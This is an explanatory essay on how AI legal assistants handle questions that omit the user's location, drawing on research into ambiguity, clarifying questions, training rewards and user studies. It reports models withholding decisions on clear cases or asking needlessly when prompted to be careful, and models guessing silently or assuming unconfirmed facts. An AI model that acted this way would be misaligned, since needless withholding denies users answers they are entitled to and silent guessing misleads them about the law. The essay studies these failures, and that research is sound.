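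Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not show it. This gap is real but probably smaller than the figures suggest. Most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success on the ambiguous ones came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones without judging any of them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

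The 95% figure also doesn't measure how often models guessed silently. The prompt called for an answer, which discourages questions, and a reply that gave both the American and the British start date would count as an answer even though it dealt with the ambiguity. The models were also old by late 2026; the newest was GPT-4.1. Newer models do more step-by-step reasoning before they reply, but this may not help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them, on average, 24% worse at holding back when they should not answer.

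Su and Cardie also ran the test with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, much as an assistant might search the web before replying. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But models asked clarifying questions even less often, and were no better at recognising ambiguous questions. The researchers suggest that a relevant passage acts as a cue that the question is answerable.

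A legal search could easily have the same effect. If someone in London asks about pepper spray without giving a location, the search might find a page on California's rule that answers the question as worded, and nothing on the page would indicate that the user is in London. This may be one reason web search raised the rate of American defaults for two of the three models that Ceron and colleagues tested.

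### Missing facts in unemployment claims

A system given the right law can still miss a gap in the facts. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Learning When Not to Decide*, with help from the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, whose staff decide who qualifies for unemployment benefit. The researchers used the department's training materials to write cases that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or missing facts that a competent official would ask for before deciding.

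One of their examples concerns a worker who quit after the employer cut their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. To qualify, the worker must have objected to the cut, and the cut must have been unreasonable. Whether it was unreasonable depends partly on whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. The description omits whether the worker objected and whether other workers' pay was cut, but it includes the local rate for the job, which makes the case look more complete than it is.

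The researchers tested four leading AI platforms. Each received the same Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. On the incomplete cases, the platforms were right only 15% of the time on average. They usually declared the claimant eligible or ineligible when they should have asked for more information, even though the guidance explains which facts an official must establish.

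More forceful prompts created the opposite problem. When Afane and colleagues told the models to withhold a decision if information was missing, the models also withheld decisions on clear cases. They cite a similar result from medicine, where prompting models to ask questions lowered their performance by 11% compared with diagnosing immediately. A general instruction to be careful seems to make models hesitate more without improving their judgment of when to hesitate.

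What worked was a procedure that the researchers call SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists:

1. Extract the facts from the description of the case.
2. Work out from the statutes and guidance what has to be established.
3. Compare the two, and list every requirement that the facts do not adequately support.
4. Decide the case only if that list is empty. Otherwise, mark it inconclusive and report what is missing.

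SPEC reached 89% accuracy overall. That figure includes the clear cases, so it can't be compared directly with the 15%, which covers only the incomplete ones. Still, it shows that models can selectively withhold a decision when a procedure makes them check for missing information first.

The study tests how systems handle missing facts but not missing locations, since every claim fell under Colorado law and the systems had access to that law. A missing location is harder to handle with a checklist because the checklist comes from the law of one jurisdiction. For pepper spray, the Californian list would differ from the English one. An assistant that chose the Californian list without saying so could complete every item and still give a Londoner the wrong answer. Afane and colleagues did not test a version adapted to missing locations, which would have to ask which jurisdiction applies before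 drawing up the rest of the list and would need a way to skip that question when the legal answer is the same everywhere.

### Why training favours an immediate answer

The raters whose judgements developers use in training often choose between two replies to the same message. Suppose the message is the pepper-spray question with no location, and one reply gives California's rule while the other asks which country the user is in. The rater did not write the message and does not know where the user lives. The Californian reply looks more complete than the clarifying question, and the comparison ends before the rater can see the better answer that the question would have led to.

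In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators invented follow-up questions and answers that described the person asking an underspecified question. These details could reverse which of two models the evaluators preferred. In the pepper-spray example, "the user lives in London" would be enough to turn the Californian reply from the better one into the worse one.

Su and Cardie explain their results in much the same way. If raters reward confident answers but not pointing out ambiguity, the model learns not to point it out. This is an interpretation, since they did not test it by training models under different rewards.

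The datasets that developers use to measure progress may also encourage models to guess. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a classifier over several widely used question-answering datasets and found that between 16% and more than 50% of the questions were underspecified. If such a dataset accepts only one answer to each question, a guess has some chance of earning a point, while a clarifying question earns nothing. A developer who used this score to choose between versions of a model would tend to pick the one that guesses.

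### Rating a reply by the conversation that follows

If the trouble is that raters stop at the first reply, one remedy is to look further ahead. Zhang, Knox and Choi developed a way to do this with simulated users. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, summarise the method, which would work roughly as follows for the pepper-spray question:

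1. Create simulated users who all ask the same question but need different answers. Here there might be four, in London, Munich, Los Angeles and New York.
2. Generate several clarifying questions. One might ask whether the user has a criminal conviction, and another which country and state the user is in.
3. Have each simulated user reply to each question.
4. Let the model answer the original question in the light of that reply.
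5. Compare each final answer with the one that the user needed, and mark as preferred the question that led to the right answer most often.

Suppose none of the four users has a conviction. If the model asks about convictions, all four give the same reply, which doesn't show where they are. If the model then falls back on California's rule, it is right for one user in four. If it asks about location instead, it gets four different replies and can answer all four users correctly. Direct answers can be compared in the same way, and giving California's rule immediately would also be right for one user in four. Training on these preferences rewards the question about location for the later answers it makes possible, which a rater who saw only the model's first response could not take into account.

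How useful asking appears depends on who the simulated users are. Asking looks essential when four users are in four different jurisdictions, but it would improve very few of the answers given by the Danish trade union's chatbot. A developer who simulated one user per jurisdiction, regardless of how many real users live in each, would train the assistant to ask too often.

### Separate rewards for when to ask and how

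The preferences in this method show which question was better but not by how much. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out this limitation in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* and propose CIGAsk, a method that gives each clarifying question a numerical score. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and has access to what the user really wants.

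The model's final answer earns a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its words match the correct answer. CIGAsk adds two rewards, one of which concerns when to ask and depends on whether the training data labels the question as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Question is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Question is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A model gets no bonus for immediately answering a clear question, so it cannot build up a good score just by never asking for clarification. It loses 0.3 each time it asks about a clear question, which discourages unnecessary asking.

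The other reward concerns how to ask. It measures how much the user's reply helped, using a quantity called counterfactual information gain:

IG = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, given the same conversation without that reply)

P is the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer. Li and colleagues take it from a model that stays frozen during training. If they used the model being trained, the reward for the same question could drift as that model changed.

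Suppose the user is in Munich. Without a location, the frozen model might give the German rule a probability of 0.10. If the assistant asks for the country and the user replies "Germany", the probability might rise to 0.60. The information gain is ln(0.60/0.10), or about 1.79. If the assistant instead asks about convictions and the reply raises the probability only to 0.11, the gain is about 0.10. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the question about the country would receive a reward of about 0.54 and the question about convictions about 0.03.

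Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Their main test was PACIFIC, a set of 1,952 questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for a company's figure without giving the year, when the data cover both 2018 and 2019. The table here compares CIGAsk with other ways of using the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
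|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Asking every time produced the worst answers. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Training on example conversations improved the answers but never led the model to ask, even though the examples contained clarifying questions. Only the added rewards produced a model that asked mainly when it should. This supports the idea that a model's reluctance to ask comes at least partly from what its training rewards.

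When the researchers removed the information-gain reward, the answers that followed a clarifying question got worse, and removing the reward for when to ask led the model to ask about far fewer of the ambiguous questions.

At the rates in the table, around six in ten of CIGAsk's clarifying questions would still be unnecessary. Only about 16% of the 1,952 questions in PACIFIC, or roughly 310, are ambiguous. The model would ask for clarification on about 270 of those and about 430 of the clear ones. The same would happen with legal questions if most users had already indicated where they were, or if most questions had the same answer everywhere. The rarer missing locations are, the less often an assistant can ask for clarification on clear questions before users find it tiresome.

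For a missing location, the reward for when to ask probably matters more than the reward for how to ask. Choosing the right question can be difficult. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could pick the one question that would make an incomplete problem solvable. According to Afane and colleagues, models managed this only 40–50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete version. But once an assistant has judged that the answer depends on the location, what to ask is mostly clear. It only has to decide how precise the location must be, and whether it needs the user's current location or the place where the user will carry the spray.

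A model trained with simulated users to ask about missing details can also help real people. Pranav and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way for image requests, then tested it with 76 people over 456 sessions. With the trained model, people produced images that matched a reference picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time, than with the untrained model. Legal questions differ from image requests because someone given the wrong country's law often can't tell, whereas a user can see what is wrong with an image.

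Neither CIGAsk nor the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi comes with the data a developer would need to apply it to missing locations. CIGAsk requires a label for each question and a correct answer for each user. For legal questions, this means knowing what the law is in each place where users are likely to be, and whether it differs between those places. Lawyers would have to supply much of that information and keep it up to date. For example, if New York passed its pepper-spray bill, the right answer for one of the four simulated users could change, and a model trained on the old answer would have learned an outdated rule.

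## Asking the user where they are

When an assistant asks for a missing location, the wording affects whether one reply is enough to identify the law, and probably how many users reply. Researchers have tested clarifying questions mainly on people searching the web, shopping or planning a trip, so most of the evidence about how users react applies to legal questions only by analogy.

### What to ask and how precisely

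For the pepper-spray question, a good reply would be:

> Which country will you be carrying it in? If it's the United States, I also need to know which state, because the limits differ between them.

The user only has to answer "Germany" or "Ohio". The assistant asked where the spray will be, which may not be where the user is now, and asked for no more precision than the law requires. It also explained why it was asking, so a user who is about to travel knows which place to name.

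A generic question such as "Could you give me more details about your situation?" may not get the user's location. A woman in Leeds who has asked whether pepper spray is legal might reply that she walks home late from work and wants something small enough for her handbag, because she could not have known which detail mattered. The assistant then has to ask again, and she has to write a second reply, when asking for her location would have required only one. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, a study of search queries, found that specific questions worked better than generic ones and that short, ambiguous queries benefited significantly from clarification. "Is pepper spray legal?" is short and, without a location, ambiguous.

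An assistant that asks for the user's city when the country would be enough collects personal information it doesn't need. If it asks only for the country when the rule varies by state, many users will have to answer a second question. For a rent increase in the United States, it should ask for the city and state together, since only some cities limit rents.

A one-word answer can still be ambiguous. Georgia is both a country and a US state, and there is a Birmingham in England and another in Alabama. The assistant can usually resolve this without asking again by naming the place in full at the start of its answer, as in "In the US state of Georgia". A user in Tbilisi will then see that the assistant has the wrong Georgia.

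Giving a reason for the question may also make answering it feel like less work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research on chatbots that had failed to understand a request. When the chatbot explained the failure and offered some options, people felt the exchange took less effort and had more trust that the chatbot was working on what they had said.

Offering places as buttons lets the user reply with one tap. Bing has shown clarifying questions this way, with up to five answers. According to *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), the number of answers barely affected how often people clicked one, and rates stayed within about 5% of the average. A legal assistant would have far more than five places to offer, so it would need buttons for the most likely ones and a text box for the rest.

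Once the assistant knows the user's location, it should use it for the rest of the conversation. If the user then asks about stun guns, asking for the location again would be unnecessary. But if the user mentions an upcoming trip to Texas, the location they gave earlier may no longer be the relevant one.

### How human advisers find out

Human advisers often find out where someone is before they discuss the problem. Most legal aid organisations in the United States serve one state or a group of counties, so their intake forms ask where the applicant lives to help determine whether they can take the case. ABA Free Legal Answers, a website where volunteer lawyers answer questions from people with low incomes, has users choose their state before they write anything. In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice publishes different versions of its online advice for England, Wales and Scotland, and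 readers can switch between them.

Legal advice forums have similar rules. Reddit's r/legaladvice requires posters to give their location, and r/LegalAdviceUK asks which part of the United Kingdom they are in. A forum has more reason than a chat assistant to insist on this up front. The first useful reply may take hours to arrive, so a volunteer who has to ask for the location could delay the answer until the next day.

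These practices support asking early, but they don't show that an assistant should ask everyone. A lawyer is usually licensed in only some jurisdictions, and a legal aid office is funded to serve a particular area, so both need the location even when the law is the same everywhere. An assistant that can discuss the law of many places needs the location only when the answer depends on it.

Location is easier to obtain than most other facts, since people generally know where they live and where something happened, and need no legal knowledge to say so. For most other facts, a form isn't enough. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of models on Chinese legal work, describes legal consultation as repeated questioning. Clients give vague accounts, omit critical facts and sometimes hide the ones that count against them. They also use legal terms loosely, and may say that someone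 defrauded them when the offence under Chinese law was illegal fundraising.

### A legal assistant that begins with the location

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, built a system that adopts the order of a human intake form. It works as follows:

1. The user types a legal question and selects a location.
2. A small language model decides whether the question lacks key information. The researchers trained it on complete and incomplete questions that GPT-4o had written from the records of court cases.
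3. If something is missing, another model predicts which facts they are, using a graph that links the facts of past cases to the legal rules those cases turned on. A language model then writes multiple-choice questions about the missing facts.
4. The system checks whether it now has enough information and, if not, asks more questions.
5. Once it has enough, it retrieves the most relevant laws and writes an answer consisting of a conclusion, the legal reasoning and suggestions for what to do.

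Asking for the location first makes sense because, as with pepper spray, it determines which other facts are worth asking about. But Yao and colleagues do not explain how the location affects the later steps. When they describe the search for relevant laws, they say the system combines the user's original question with the clarifying questions and the chosen answers, but they don't mention the location. It is also unclear whether users must give a location, because they say in the introduction that the system requires one but describe in the conclusion a button that allows users to select one.

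Yao and colleagues asked 100 users to compare the system's output with that of GPT-4o and two commercial legal assistants, without telling them which was which. Users scored accuracy and satisfaction from 1 to 5 and chose the system they would prefer to use.

| System | Preferred by | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Legal Assistant | 90% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Callidus AI | 5% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
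| GPT-4o | 3% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| AI Lawyer | 2% | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The preference is overwhelming, but the accuracy scores are weak evidence that the answers were right, because they are users' own ratings. A user can easily give a high mark to a clear, detailed answer that applies the wrong state's law. Yao and colleagues do not say whether any of the users were lawyers or what they asked about. They also did not test a version without the location step, so the results can't show how much that step contributed. The results do suggest that people will accept a system that asks them questions before it answers, at least when they have agreed to take part in a test.

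### Lessons from web search

Much of the research on how people react to clarifying questions is about search engines and predates the widespread use of chat assistants. It is still useful as history, partly because one of its standard examples is a query with a missing location.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people carry out search tasks, such as gathering information about Bellevue, Washington. Some people used a plain search engine. Others saw a clarifying question above the results, with answers they could click to refine the search. The researchers wrote questions at three levels of quality and checked the quality ratings in a pilot study.

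| Quality | Example | Times shown | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" | 297 | 26% |
| Middle | "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?" | 224 | 66% |
| High | "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" | 239 | 63% |

The low-quality question assumes the wrong place, as an assistant would if it asked a user in London which Californian city they lived in. The middle-quality question guesses one place, Bellevue in Nebraska. A plain "no" would leave every other Bellevue possible, but users could also choose "No, Bellevue in Washington". That may be why people clicked on middle-quality questions as often as on the best ones.

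Across all three groups, people clicked on an answer about half the time. The rest of the time they may have carried on without answering, since, as *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, someone using a search engine can skip the question and go straight to the results. When a chat assistant replies with only a question, a user who ignores it leaves without an answer. The click rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would abandon a chat. The true number could be higher or lower than the click rate suggests, because a user with no other way to get an answer also has more reason to reply.

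People were no more satisfied after two high-quality clarifying questions than after none, with an average score of 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both cases. The average was 2.97 after two low-quality questions, and 3.04 after a low-quality question followed by a high-quality one. Scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of about 1.2, so these small differences may be due to chance. However, about 65% of helpfulness ratings were positive after two high-quality questions, compared with 25% when there were no questions.

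*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that high-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while low- and middle-quality ones did harm, so it might be better to ask nothing than to ask one of those. For a legal assistant, asking "Are you in California?" when the user could be anywhere may therefore be worse than not asking.

There is also some evidence from discussion forums. *Conversational Information Seeking* describes research by Tavakoli and colleagues, who found that most clarifying questions on forums tried to establish which of several meanings the poster intended. Posters were very likely to answer such questions. Questions about location are similar to these, since the same legal question can have different answers in different places.

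### How people react in a chat

Zheng and colleagues tested clarifying questions in a chat assistant with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each task had firm requirements, such as installation within a week. Half the participants received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Language models had written the recommendations in advance, and the researchers had checked them. Two of the three recommendations each person received deliberately broke one of the requirements.

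| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood the user's needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of participants agreed that answering the questions was an extra effort, and 91% found them relevant. But people who had answered questions checked the recommendations less carefully and accepted more faulty ones. The effect was strongest when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of these recommendations, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere.

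Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that they have settled that part of the task, or they may relax when they see their own preference reflected in the recommendation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, and both could apply to location. A user who has said "California" and receives an answer beginning "In California" may trust the rest without checking it, even if the assistant gives the wrong weight limit.

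Users might well miss such an error. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the linked source. A misquoted legal limit is a factual error of this kind. Asking for the location therefore makes it more important to check the answer against the law of that place. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that systems should apply extra checks to the parts of an answer that depend on what the user has just told them.

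The experiment does not show how many people would leave if an assistant asked them a question, because participants were paid volunteers who could not see a recommendation until they had answered. The researchers also chose each question as the best of three candidates, so an assistant's questions may be worse. The findings therefore support asking one or two well-chosen questions, but not a long series of them.

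Pranav and colleagues came closer to measuring patience in their study of image requests, because people could stop answering at any time and have the assistant create the image. The assistant would ask up to 15 questions, but people answered a median of three per image, and in at least a quarter of cases they answered at most one. An assistant that needs the user's location should therefore ask for it first.

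People may have stopped answering questions for reasons besides impatience. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the assistant trained to ask better questions, compared with 4.90 from the untrained version. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer on average, so each took more reading. The researchers had offered participants a bonus for good results, which gave them a reason to continue that ordinary users lack.

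Neither experiment shows how many people leave a legal conversation when asked where they are. A company that runs an assistant could estimate this by asking some users for their location, answering others directly, and comparing how many in each group continue. It would need to interpret the results carefully, because someone who leaves after a direct answer may think they have what they need, even if the answer is for the wrong country.

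### From the facts to the right law

Getting a location helps only if the assistant then applies the right law. *DLawBench* shows how a model can collect the facts and still fail to do this. The benchmark uses 461 court cases from China and the United States. For each case, the model had up to ten turns to interview a simulated client, who knew the facts but described them as a layperson would. The model then wrote a legal memo, and a panel of other models scored the interview and the memo against the court's findings.

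The best model, GPT-5.5, included 83.7% of the facts in its memo but scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but resolved none of the legal issues. It based its analysis on the client's belief that the employer had underpaid their wages. It should first have asked whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, and whether a later employer was a separate company.

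An assistant could make the same kind of mistake with pepper spray. Suppose a user in Munich gives their location, their age and the can's weight of two ounces, and asks whether the can is small enough to carry. Even knowing the location, the assistant might give an answer shaped by American law, checking the weight but never asking about the approval mark, which the German answer depends on.

Gathering facts may still be useful. Across the 26 models in *DLawBench*, those that were better at drawing out information were almost always better at legal reasoning too, with a correlation of 0.94. However, the benchmark's clients are simulated, and its American cases come from federal courts, so it is probably a poor test of whether models can handle differences between state laws.

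### Delay, silence and uncertainty about the place

Asking delays the answer for every user, and some will leave before they get it. An assistant can limit the harm by including a useful warning with the question:

> Carrying pepper spray is a crime in some countries, including England, so it's best to check before you buy any. Where will you carry it?

A user in London who closes the window after reading the warning already knows enough to avoid an offence. The warning doesn't help a user in Ohio much, but it takes only a few seconds to read. How much delay is acceptable depends on how likely and how harmful a wrong answer would be.

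Sometimes nobody is available to tell the assistant where they are, such as when it is drafting replies to a company's emails overnight or writing a summary for a printed leaflet. If it asks anyway, the reader gets no answer. The operator can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting the location in advance, as the forums do when they make it a condition of posting. Otherwise, the assistant has to cover more than one place or state which one it has assumed.

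Other users are willing to answer but don't know which place counts. A woman who lives in New Jersey and works from home for a New York company may not know which state's employment law protects her. Someone who orders pepper spray from a German website for delivery to Manchester may think German law applies. Asking these users "Which jurisdiction applies?" would leave them to solve the problem they need help with. The assistant should instead ask for plain facts, such as where they do the work or where the parcel will arrive, and use those to work out which law applies. If the answer depends on two places, it needs to ask for both.

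People also give wrong answers to questions they think they understand. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people answered questions about products they were trying to find, and 12–17% of their answers were incorrect. People are less likely to be wrong about their own country than about the details of a product, but they may name their home when the assistant needs their destination. If the assistant starts its answer with the place and what the user would be doing there, the user has a chance to notice the mistake. For example, "For carrying it in England" is clearer than "In England" to someone who lives there and is packing for Berlin.

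### When users would rather not say

Location is more sensitive when the conduct in question may be illegal. Someone who asks whether they can order abortion pills or possess cannabis may not want to add that they live in a state that bans it, because the question and the state together could suggest that they were considering an offence.

The worry has some basis. In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and prosecutors charged them both. Prosecutors have also begun to use conversations with chatbots. In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles cited a man's ChatGPT history when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire.

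People may assume that a conversation with a chatbot about the law is protected like one with a lawyer. Attorney–client privilege generally allows a client to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that the privilege did not protect documents that a fraud defendant had created with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities. He also ruled that the separate protection for material prepared for a legal case did not apply, because the defendant's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude.

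The ruling is narrower than it may seem. It concerned a defendant's work on his own case after he had hired lawyers, not an ordinary question about whether something is legal. It does not bind other courts or give police access to everyone's conversations. But a user deciding whether to name their state should not count on privilege to keep the answer private.

Withholding the state may also protect the user's privacy less than they expect. A company may already be able to estimate a user's location from their IP address, as OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's search feature shows. An assistant should therefore not suggest that a user who declines to name a place is anonymous.

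It can still avoid collecting more than it needs. A state with millions of residents reveals much less about someone than a town or a postcode, so asking only for the level that matters protects privacy as well as saving effort. The assistant can also make it clear that answering is optional:

> The law on this varies by state. You can tell me which state you mean, or I can set out the main differences so you can find yours.

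If the assistant asks which state the user means rather than where they live, the user can get the right law without saying that it applies to them. They might be asking for a friend or researching a novel.

If the user won't give a location, the assistant has to keep treating it as unknown. Models struggle to do this when clients withhold information. In *DLawBench*, they performed worse with simulated clients who were reluctant to elaborate than with cooperative ones, while clients who challenged them lowered performance much less. One reluctant client, in a dispute over a photograph in an online report, was evasive about whether the photograph identified anyone and where the report had come from. Kimi-K2.6 assumed that the photograph did identify someone and that the report was fabricated, and it resolved none of the legal issues. An assistant would make the same mistake if it picked a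 likely state for a user who won't name one and wrote as though the user had confirmed it.

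## Describing the law in several jurisdictions

When a user won't name a place, or nobody is there to ask, an assistant can describe the law in several places and let the reader pick the law that applies. The answer takes longer to read, and the assistant has more chances to make a mistake.

### Lists, groups and generic answers

The simplest arrangement gives each place its own entry:

> - England and Scotland: illegal without government permission.
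> - Germany: legal from age 14 if the can has an official test mark.
> - California: adults with no felony or assault conviction may carry up to 2.5 ounces for self-defence.
> - New York: adults with no felony or assault conviction may carry a pocket-sized can that meets state rules.

This list is 57 words long. The assistant could instead sort the same five places by rule, which takes 44 words:

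> England and Scotland ban pepper spray unless you have government permission. Germany allows it from age 14 if the can has an official test mark. California and New York allow it for adults with no felony or assault conviction. California limits the can to 2.5 ounces, and New York requires a pocket-sized can that meets state rules.

Including Wales, where the same Act applies, would add five words to the list but only one to the grouped answer. If the rules are about equally long, a list's length is roughly proportional to the number of places. A grouped answer states each rule once, so its length depends mainly on the number of different rules. It must also name the places, but names are short, and a phrase such as "all other states" can replace dozens of them.

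If the fifty American states followed only five different rules of 15 words each, an answer that grouped the states by rule would take 135 words, 75 for the rules and 60 for the state names. A full list would take 750. If every state had its own rule, grouping would save nothing. Grouping works well in some areas of law. For example, all fifty states have adopted at least part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings, according to *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025).

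To group places, the assistant has to decide which differences matter. It could put Germany, California and New York together under "allowed with restrictions", but then a user in Munich would not learn about the test mark. It can also report differences that don't exist. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested legal research companies' tools for comparing state laws. One, Westlaw AI, reported that 41 states defined "employer" differently from federal law, when those states had copied the federal thresholds.

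A generic answer avoids these decisions because it names no places. The earlier pepper spray example takes only 16 words, and it would stay that length no matter how many places had their own rules. But 152 of the 247 legal queries that Ceron and colleagues collected asked for a fact that a single source could verify, and a generic answer leaves users with such questions to look up the fact themselves.

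### Finding the right entry

Readers have to find their own jurisdiction in the answer, such as Germany for someone in Munich or New York for someone in Brooklyn. This is easy in a short list but slower when the answer groups places by rule, because the name could be under any of the rules. The surveys that lawyers compile are designed to be easy to search rather than short. *AI for Statutory Simplification* describes tables on unemployment insurance with one row per state and one column per subtopic. Most of them have 53 rows because they include the capital and two territories. Nobody reads such a table from top to bottom, so its length hardly slows the reader. A chat reply in paragraphs is harder to search, so an assistant that covers more than a few places should start each entry with the place name and list the entries alphabetically.

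The reader then has to judge whether an exception applies. A Californian with an old conviction needs to know whether it counts as a felony, which the entry doesn't explain. Someone taking a spray to a street festival in Cologne would find nothing in the German entry about bans at public events. An answer of a given length has to leave out more exceptions as it covers more places.

Models drop important details when they write less. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared models' answers when they had and had not been told that the user preferred short replies. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median length fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median length fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of critical items fell from 96% to 89%. Both models cut optional details more heavily than critical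 ones. An assistant that fits five jurisdictions into the space of one is under similar pressure to cut, though the study did not test such answers.

Readers also have to notice when their place is missing. Someone in Toronto will probably see that the pepper-spray list doesn't include Canada. Someone in Cardiff may assume that the entry for England covers Wales, which is true for pepper spray but not for rental law.

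A missing place is harder to interpret when a list names only the places that have a certain rule. Afane, Hariri and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial tool, which states may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefit. Its list left out both Alabama and Alaska. Alaska has no such law, but Alabama does, and a reader could not have told from the list which omission was a mistake. An assistant can reduce this risk by naming the places it checked and found to have no such rule, and by adding a sentence such as "I haven't covered other countries, so tell me if yours is missing."

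### How errors add up

Suppose each entry has a probability e of being wrong, and that an error in one entry makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each entry is then right with probability 1 − e, and all k entries are right with probability (1 − e)^k. The probability that the list contains at least one error is therefore:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)^k

With e = 0.1 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten entries it is about 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%.

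Most readers use only one entry, so a longer list doesn't raise their risk. A user in Munich who reads only the German entry has a 10% chance of reading an error, however long the list is. The 41% chance of at least one error applies to someone who relies on all five entries, such as a retailer deciding where it can sell the spray. A traveller who needs three of the entries faces a risk of 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%.

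The formula assumes that errors are independent, and some evidence from outside law supports this. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies and checked each fact. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no measurable effect on later facts. They also planted an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and found that the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before.

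Legal errors may be less independent, because the same misunderstanding can affect many places. On the question about food stamps, Westlaw AI wrongly listed 20 states, often because it had misread laws on child support deductions. If one misunderstanding made all five pepper-spray entries wrong together, the list would have only a 10% chance of containing an error, but that error would give every reader the wrong law. Grouping jurisdictions has a similar effect, since misstating the British rule misleads readers in both England and Scotland.

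The formula also assumes that e stays the same as the list grows. In the biographies, 94.5% of facts were correct when the researchers asked for 100 words, but 90.5% when they asked for 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well, because accuracy fell more when the model stayed on one topic than when it covered several. A list that covers a new place in each entry may therefore lose less accuracy than a long account of one place's law.

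A test of Lexis+ AI gives more direct evidence about legal lists. The tool can survey every state at once or up to three that the user selects. On 24 questions about who is excluded from unemployment insurance, its accuracy was 66% when it surveyed every state and 83% when it covered three at a time. The difference was only four answers, and Afane and colleagues had found the two modes about equally accurate overall in their first tests. But half of the answers changed between modes, so what a user reads about their own state can depend on how many others the tool covers.

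### Accuracy in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

An error rate of 10% is convenient for arithmetic, but the real rate can be much higher and varies between places. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, measured it for three cities as follows:

1. They took 100 legal problems from posts on r/legaladvice, with 25 each on housing, employment and family law and another 25 on crime and traffic.
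2. They rewrote each problem in one or two sentences plus a question, and removed terms that gave away the place.
3. They put every problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times over, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite the exact provision that supported the answer and summarise it.
4. They asked each question ten times and kept the most common response, which left 900 responses in all.
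5. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

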